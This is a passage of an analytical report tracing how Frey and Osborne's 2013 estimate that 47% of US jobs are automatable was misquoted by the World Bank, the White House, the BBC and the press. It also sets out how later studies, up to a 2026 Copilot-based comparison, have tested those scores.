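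At the front of its second report, Citi put the World Bank's figures in one graphic with 47% for the United States and 35% for the United Kingdom, and credited all of them to the World Bank. The American and British figures are the share of employment at high risk of automation, while the World Bank's note describes its own as probabilities "weighted by employment", which makes each one an average probability across all workers. Frey's chapter added to the confusion by calling the Chinese and Indian figures "equivalent" to the 47%, and by labelling the World Bank's estimates as the share of employment at "high risk".

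Haldane's speech at the Bank of England allows a fairer comparison because he gave weighted counts for both countries, 15 million jobs in the UK and 80 million in the United States. The table shows these as shares of about 31 million British jobs and the 138 million American jobs in the 2013 paper.

| | High-risk share | Probability-weighted count, as a share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35% | about 48% |
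| United States | 47% | about 58% |
| OECD average | – | 57% |
| India | – | 69% |
| China | – | 77% |

The 58% figure for the United States is approximate, since Haldane may have used a different employment total, but it fits the World Bank's statement that estimates for the United States and Europe ranged from 50% to 60%. On this measure the United States is close to the OECD average rather than ten points below it, and its gap with China shrinks from 30 points to about 19. Frey and colleagues were probably right that China and India had more automatable work than the United States, but their graphic exaggerated the difference.

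The press soon credited the figures to the wrong institutions. The World Bank had calculated them using Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, but Business Insider's article on Carney's Liverpool lecture, *Mark Carney*, attributed the 57% for the OECD to "research by Citi and Oxford University". Citi and Oxford later encouraged this reading. *Technology at Work v4.0*, published in June 2019, asked whether the fear of automation had been overdone. In the introduction on Oxford's website, Frey (2019) wrote that "we (together with the World Bank)" had identified the risks of 57%, 69% and 77%.

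In a speech in October 2016, the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, cited the higher, unadjusted figures of 69% for India, 77% for China and 85% for Ethiopia. International Business Times quotes him as attributing them to "research based on World Bank data" and adding the condition "if this is true". Headlines such as Business Standard's *Automation threatens 69% jobs in India* omitted the condition. Devex's *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift* called the figures a "troubling prediction", although they measured technical feasibility and were not a forecast.

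By May 2017 Kim's message had become starker. Business Insider's *The head of the World Bank is pushing a terrifying prediction* reported him as telling a conference in Los Angeles that about two-thirds of jobs in the developing world might be lost. His staff had written only that machines could technically do those jobs, and had advised most developing countries not to worry about large net losses in the short term. Brookings (2017), the Washington think tank that had hosted his October speech, was more careful and reprinted both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates for Africa.

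### The White House and low-paid work

The White House used the scores to ask whose jobs were most exposed. In February 2016 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, published its annual economic report. For the chapter on technology, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation*, its economists matched each occupation's automation probability to its median hourly wage. They sorted the occupations into three pay ranges and found the median probability in each:

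| Occupation's median hourly wage | Median automation probability |
|---|---|
| Under $20 | 0.83 |
| $20 to $40 | 0.31 |
| Over $40 | 0.04 |

Frey and Osborne had already found that the risk of automation falls as pay rises, but the Council of Economic Advisers made the pattern much easier to grasp with three numbers. The council reasonably concluded that occupations that are easier to automate tend to pay less. It went too far in describing the scores as probabilities that an occupation "will be automated into obsolescence", because Frey and Osborne had judged only whether machines could do the work.

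The Council argued that the figures showed the need for "a robust training and education agenda", and gave two examples. One was the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which President Obama signed in July 2014 to consolidate funding for retraining and match workers with employers. The other was TechHire, a programme the administration launched in March 2015, partly to prepare people aged 17 to 29 for jobs in information technology. Both were older than the wage analysis, so the analysis served to defend existing policy. TechHire was also an odd response to the problem the Council had described, since many of the low-paid workers it had in mind would be over 29.

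The misreadings began on the day of publication. Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) reported an "83 percent chance" that robots would take over low-wage workers' jobs in the years ahead. HuffPost's *White House Predicts Robots May Take Over Many Jobs That Pay $20* called this a forecast that the workers would lose their jobs. CIO's *U.S. sees robots taking well-paying jobs* used the word "median" for the middle pay range, but presented the median for low-paid workers as a maximum, writing that their risk was "as high as 83%".

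Two days later, Furth (2016) objected in *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* that workers' chances of losing their jobs to automation in their lifetimes were much lower than the Council's percentages. He thought machines were more likely to take over some of a worker's tasks. Furth was right that the Council had not estimated when, or whether, employers would automate. But he too described the 83% as the chance that a low-wage job would be automated.

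### From a median to "83 percent of jobs"

The White House later made a different mistake by turning the median into a share of jobs. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* stated that "83 percent of jobs" paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. It gave 31% for jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4% for those paying more. These are the three median probabilities from February, rewritten as percentages of jobs. The title of the chart beside the text refers to the "Share of Jobs with High Probability of Automation", but the axis is labelled "Median Probability of Automation, Percent".

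If five low-paid occupations had scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.83, 0.40 and 0.10, the median would be 0.83, but only three of them (60%) would be above Frey and Osborne's cut-off for high risk. Raising the two lowest scores to 0.80 and 0.75 would leave the median unchanged but put all five occupations at high risk. The share of jobs at high risk also depends on how many people work in each occupation, which a median across occupations does not reflect.

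The error also affects the claim that only 4% of well-paid jobs would come under pressure, which has no basis in the February analysis. A median score of 0.04 means that at least half of the best-paid occupations score 0.04 or lower, but nearly half could still be at high risk.

The new wording was circulating by July 2016. Nextgov's *Make Less Than $20 an Hour?* (2016), an article about a speech by the Council's chairman, Jason Furman, reported that the Council considered "83 percent of jobs" paying under $20 an hour likely to be automated. The article does not make clear whether Furman or the reporter made the mistake. In February, Furman had told journalists only that the risk "varies enormously based on what your salary is", which is a fair summary of the medians.

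In December the Executive Office of the President gave both the 47% and the OECD's 9% for the country as a whole, so readers could see how far researchers disagreed. It gave only the 83% for low-paid workers, in a chart. The chart directly below, based on Arntz and colleagues' study, showed 44% of Americans who had not finished high school in highly automatable jobs. The 44% is a share of workers, while the 83% is a median score, but the page has no warning against comparing them.

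Elsewhere in the same report, the Council's economists made a more careful estimate of their own. They used job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology to judge what share of jobs in each driving occupation self-driving vehicles might threaten. The range was 80% to 100% for heavy truck drivers but 30% to 40% for school bus drivers, who also look after children. Of 3.7 million driving jobs, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million could be threatened or substantially altered, possibly over decades, without counting any new jobs. They suggested helping displaced drivers with job-search assistance, training, apprenticeships and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job.

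## The press, the standard citation and the later evidence

Most people who know the 47% figure got it from a newspaper, an online quiz or the opening paragraph of a report on something else. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found over 4,100 citations of the study on Google Scholar in August 2019. A year later, *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a University of Oxford case study for Britain's national research assessment, gave a count of 7,625. By October 2026 there were more than 22,500, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work*. The increase between 2019 and 2020 is larger than the later average of about 2,400 a year, so the first two counts may have treated the working paper and the journal article differently.

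Authors cite the study for different reasons. Britain's Office for National Statistics called it a "blueprint" that later researchers built on or tried to replicate. Brown, Lloyd and Souto Otero (2018) cited it in *The prospects for skills and employment in an age of digital disruption* as probably the most visible example of bleak research on automation.

In *Constructing the 'Future of Work'*, Schlögl, Weiss and Prainsack analysed 195 documents that governments, think tanks, consultancies and international organisations published between 2013 and 2018. They found that most of the documents treated technology as a prime cause of labour-market problems and left it mainly to individuals to respond by improving their skills. Deloitte, Carney and the White House all used the Frey–Osborne scores to argue for training.

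### The BBC's calculator

In 2015 the BBC worked with Frey and Osborne on an online tool that gave readers the estimated chance, as a percentage, that their own job would be automated. The tool had 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week, according to the University of Oxford. The American broadcaster NPR had a similar tool before the BBC did. Recruiter's *Will your job fall victim to computers?* (2015) reported in June that it had no entry for recruiters.

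The BBC's *Will a robot take your job?* let readers type in a job title to see how likely it was that the job "could be automated within the next two decades". The journalists matched the American scores to British job categories and added British figures for pay and employment. Where a British category covered several American occupations, they took a weighted average of the scores. If half the workers in a category did work scored at 0.95 and the other half did work scored at 0.05, everyone in it would see 50%, which is far from the score for either kind of work.

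Journalists got 8%, while telephone salespeople, typists and legal secretaries topped the list. Under the 2013 method, the 8% is the chance that machines could do all of a journalist's tasks. Many users probably read their percentage as their chance of losing their job, which also depends on cost, demand and their employer. The BBC used further decimal places to rank jobs with the same percentage, which is more precision than 70 yes-or-no labels can support.

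The BBC's guide, quoted in ScienceAlert's *Here's how you can find out if your job is at risk*, explained that nurses and social workers were fairly safe because caring for people requires empathy. Business Insider's *This terrifying tool shows you whether or not robots will take your job* added that the riskiest jobs involved squeezing into small spaces or handling small objects. That is the opposite of Frey and Osborne's theory, in which cramped spaces and finger dexterity make a job harder to automate. Coelli and Borland later found a similar pattern in the full list of scores, so the claim was not simply a reporter's mistake.

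### From "susceptible" to "destroyed"

In the title of their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne ask how "susceptible" jobs are to computerisation. Business Insider wrote that "at least 47%" of American employment might be automated in the next 20 years, presenting the estimate as a minimum and adding a deadline. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, ran an article headed "Australia must prepare for massive job losses due to automation". By 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-technology think tank in Washington, was attributing the claim that "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed" to Frey and Osborne.

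In *Behind those headlines*, written for general readers, Coelli and Borland (2019) complained that headlines had almost entirely lost the distinction between what machines could do and what would happen. Axios (2019) recalled reactions ranging from "robot hysteria to outraged denunciation".

Frey and Osborne's own institution, the Oxford Martin School, was inconsistent too. In June 2019 it called the 47% estimate a "startling prediction about the future of work". In November 2026 it explained on its website that the estimate did not predict how many jobs would disappear or when. The same page repeats the White House's mistaken claim about 83% of low-paid jobs.

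### Did the experts know the jobs?

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, focused on the 70 occupations that the Oxford panel had labelled by hand. The panel judged 37 of them fully automatable. Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions, and the experts seem to have had little information beyond a short job description and a list of tasks.

The 37 occupations included accountants and auditors. O\*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers, advising managers on financial controls and conferring with company officials. An occupation was supposed to get a 1 only if machines could do all of its tasks, so this label is hard to defend. Coelli and Borland also argued that interpreting information is usually beyond AI. Language models have since made that argument much weaker, but the panel was judging the technology of 2013.

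The experts on the panel were also told to assume that enough data would be available, but collecting the data is part of the job for many professionals. Of the 13 non-routine professional and technical occupations that the panel labelled automatable, 12 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information". Coelli and Borland also suspected that machine-learning experts overrate machine learning, but they supported this only with analogies, such as surgeons' faith in their own treatments.

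Their most interesting finding is that only some of the bottlenecks fit the theory. Occupations with high automation probabilities needed less originality and persuasion, as predicted, but they needed more manual dexterity and involved more work in cramped spaces. The difference in dexterity was about one point on O\*NET's scale between an occupation with a probability of 0 and one with a probability of 1.

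This is less of a contradiction than Coelli and Borland suggest. Manual jobs tend to need little originality or negotiation, so a model can give them high scores even if dexterity lowers the score. When they put all nine ratings into one regression on the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped spaces lowered the chance that an occupation was labelled automatable. Finger dexterity and negotiation still had the wrong sign, though estimates for nine overlapping ratings from 70 occupations are unreliable.

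A deeper problem is that one real bottleneck should be enough to stop automation. Roofers rarely need to negotiate, but they handle awkward materials on sloping, irregular surfaces. If machines cannot do that, it makes no difference how easy the rest of the job is. Frey and Osborne nevertheless gave roofers a score of 0.90.

### What the machine learning added

The classifier did well when tested on the occupations the panel had felt surest about. The other 632 presumably included many harder cases, so the AUC of 0.894 probably overstates how well the classifier would have matched the panel's opinions on those. The University of Oxford claims only that the test showed the results were "at least self-consistent".

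The classifier was not the reason the headline figure was so high. Coelli and Borland replaced it with a logit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and then with an extended version that allows for curves and interactions. Both gave a higher share of jobs at high risk than the original scores:

| Cut-off | Frey–Osborne scores | Logit | Extended logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
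| 0.7 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The original scores give 48% instead of 47% because Coelli and Borland used slightly different employment data. All three models started from a panel that had labelled just over half of its occupations automatable, and at the usual cut-off of 0.7 each put about half of jobs at high risk.

Frey and Osborne also read too much into the distribution of the scores. Most were close to 0 or 1, which they took as a sign of two waves of automation separated by a plateau. Coelli and Borland thought this clustering was much more likely to be a by-product of the type of model and the even split of labels. They were right to object, because a score of 0.5 indicates uncertainty about whether an occupation is automatable, not that it will be automated later than one with a score of 0.9.

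### Checking the scores against jobs and pay

Technical feasibility is hard to test with employment figures, because they also depend on costs, regulation and public resistance, which Frey and Osborne left out. Automation can make a service cheaper and raise demand for it, so that employment grows even as machines take over some of the work. Jobs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a pandemic. The growth or decline of a high-risk occupation therefore does not show whether its score was right.

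Coelli and Borland therefore tested whether the scores helped to explain which American occupations grew faster between 2013 and 2018, rather than whether 47% of jobs had gone. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the rest by 10.9%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The full range of scores explained growth better, with predicted growth 6.6 percentage points lower for a score of 1 than for a score of 0.

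That link mostly vanished once they grouped occupations by the older categories of routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive work. The 6.6 points shrank to 2.7, with a standard error of 2.9. The link had largely reflected the already known weakness of routine office and sales jobs. These had grown by only about 1%, compared with 11% to 12% for the other groups, and 81% of the workers in them were in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group.

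This is the most damaging result for the 2013 paper, whose most notable claim was that automation would spread beyond routine work. It is not conclusive, though, because five years is much less than "a decade or two", and some of Frey and Osborne's most distinctive scores were for jobs such as driving, where the technology to replace workers was not yet widely available.

ITIF's *Oops* covered 2013 to the end of 2021. The think tank, which has also published an article called "All Automation Is Good Automation", pointed out that the American economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment had grown by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, which it described as the riskiest occupation, and fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the safest. Two occupations are weak evidence, and choosing telemarketers, which scored 0.99, would have supported the opposite conclusion.

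ITIF's more useful figure is a correlation of 0.26 across occupations. Its wording is muddled, but it evidently meant that occupations with higher risk scores tended to have slightly weaker employment growth. A correlation of that size accounts for about 7% of the variation in growth, which is weak support for the scores as a guide to employment. It also does not justify ITIF's conclusion that Frey and Osborne "got it so wrong", because they had not forecast a loss of jobs.

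The newest check is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It compares the 2013 scores with the "AI applicability score", which Tomlinson and colleagues built from 200,000 conversations in 2024 with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. This score reflects how much of an occupation's work people were successfully using Copilot for. Tomlinson and colleagues listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest, and Broady and colleagues could match 70 of these to the 2013 scores. They then looked at employment and pay from 2019 to 2024.

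| Frey–Osborne risk | Occupations | Occupations that lost jobs | Average employment change | Average wage change | Average AI applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% | 0.17 |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% | 0.21 |
| Low | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% | 0.29 |

The low-risk occupations did best, as the scores would suggest, but the moderate group lost more jobs on average than the high-risk group. This is because employment of models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%, and the averages count every occupation equally regardless of size. Without models, the high-risk average is about −6%, like the moderate group's, and its wage growth falls from 26% to about 23%. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51% and of switchboard operators by 47%, whereas employment of forklift and industrial tractor operators, whose score is 0.93, grew by 28%.

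The sample is also unusual because it includes only the occupations at the top and bottom of a list ranked by how applicable Copilot was to them. It therefore leaves out most of the 702 occupations, including cashiers and lorry drivers. The period includes the pandemic and ends only two years after the launch of ChatGPT, so the data give little indication of how generative AI will affect employment. Total employment rose by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable.

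The last column of the table shows that, in this sample, the occupations Frey and Osborne considered safest were on average the ones where Copilot was most useful. They gave writers and authors an automation score of 0.04 and roofers 0.90, but the Copilot scores are 0.45 for writers and 0.01 for roofers. The two measures are not equivalent, since Copilot is a chatbot that cannot do physical work, and its scores reflect how much it helps workers rather than whether it could replace them. Even so, the comparison suggests that the 2013 panel was too confident that creative work would be among the last to be automated.

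A direct test of the 47% would check whether working machines can now do every task on an occupation's O\*NET list, regardless of employment in that occupation. Frey and Osborne gave only a loose time frame, so finding in 2026 that machines still can't do all of a given occupation's tasks would not necessarily contradict them, but the time frame will no longer be a defence by the mid-2030s.

### The authors' revisions

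According to the University of Oxford, Osborne told a House of Commons committee in 2016 that even creative jobs might be at risk in the long term, and also worried that new occupations might pay less than those they replaced, which would increase inequality.

In 2017, Osborne worked with Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and the education company Pearson on a different question, which was what skills employers would want in 2030. The answer depends on much more than what machines can do, but it is closer to what a school or training scheme needs to know. The Oxford Martin School credits the resulting report, *The Future of Skills*, with informing an educational programme for young people in Poland and classroom resources for teachers.

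In September 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne reassessed their original paper. Meyer (2023) describes their reassessment in the Fortune article *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*. They thought social intelligence had become a weaker bottleneck to automation in remote interactions, such as telemarketing, but still protected work done in person. They also expected AI's tendency to produce false information to discourage firms from trusting it with long-standing customers.

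Frey and Osborne thought the other two bottlenecks still mostly limited automation. AI could imitate Shakespeare, but Frey doubted that anyone could prompt it to produce something entirely new, and expected "sequels rather than breakthroughs". Machines also still worked better in orderly places such as automated warehouses than on the open road. Frey and Osborne expected AI mainly to make jobs easier, which would let less skilled people compete for them and push down wages, as Uber had done to taxi drivers' pay. They did not issue a new headline figure.

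Parts of that assessment soon became outdated. By July 2026 Broady and colleagues could cite progress on all three bottlenecks. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas could recover after dropping an object, without separate training for each task. Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code, only to review what AI wrote. In one study, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. A high test score does not prove that a model can calm an angry customer, but in 2013 Frey and Osborne had considered recognising emotions in real time a serious obstacle.

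### The figure in 2025 and 2026

Discussions of AI and jobs still often begin with the 47% figure. In *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*, a September 2025 interview with Frey on the SuperDataScience podcast, the host claimed that statistics about how much of a job AI will automate almost always go back to the 2013 paper. That is an exaggeration now that researchers have newer measures, such as the one based on Copilot.

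The Spectator's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) cites the figure near its opening and claims that every serious forecast since has "done the same thing" by breaking jobs into tasks and scoring them. But Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, and their critics proposed scoring tasks instead. The website Will Robots Take My Job uses a method similar to Frey and Osborne's with newer data and suggests, despite their warning, that the American result might apply worldwide.

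Deloitte, which commissioned the first British estimate, opens its recent briefing *Machines* with the figure "up to 47%" and then argues against pessimism. Between 2004 and 2024, Britain lost about 700,000 manufacturing jobs and 600,000 secretarial jobs, but total employment rose by 16%. Deloitte's economists expect that pattern to continue, although they acknowledge that many experts think AI will be different because it can take over creative and unstructured work.

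Parliament was still consulting Frey in July 2026, when he gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Osborne's current Exeter College profile, *Professor Maike Osborne*, describes the 2013 finding as 47% of US jobs being "at risk of being automatable", which limits the claim to what machines could do.
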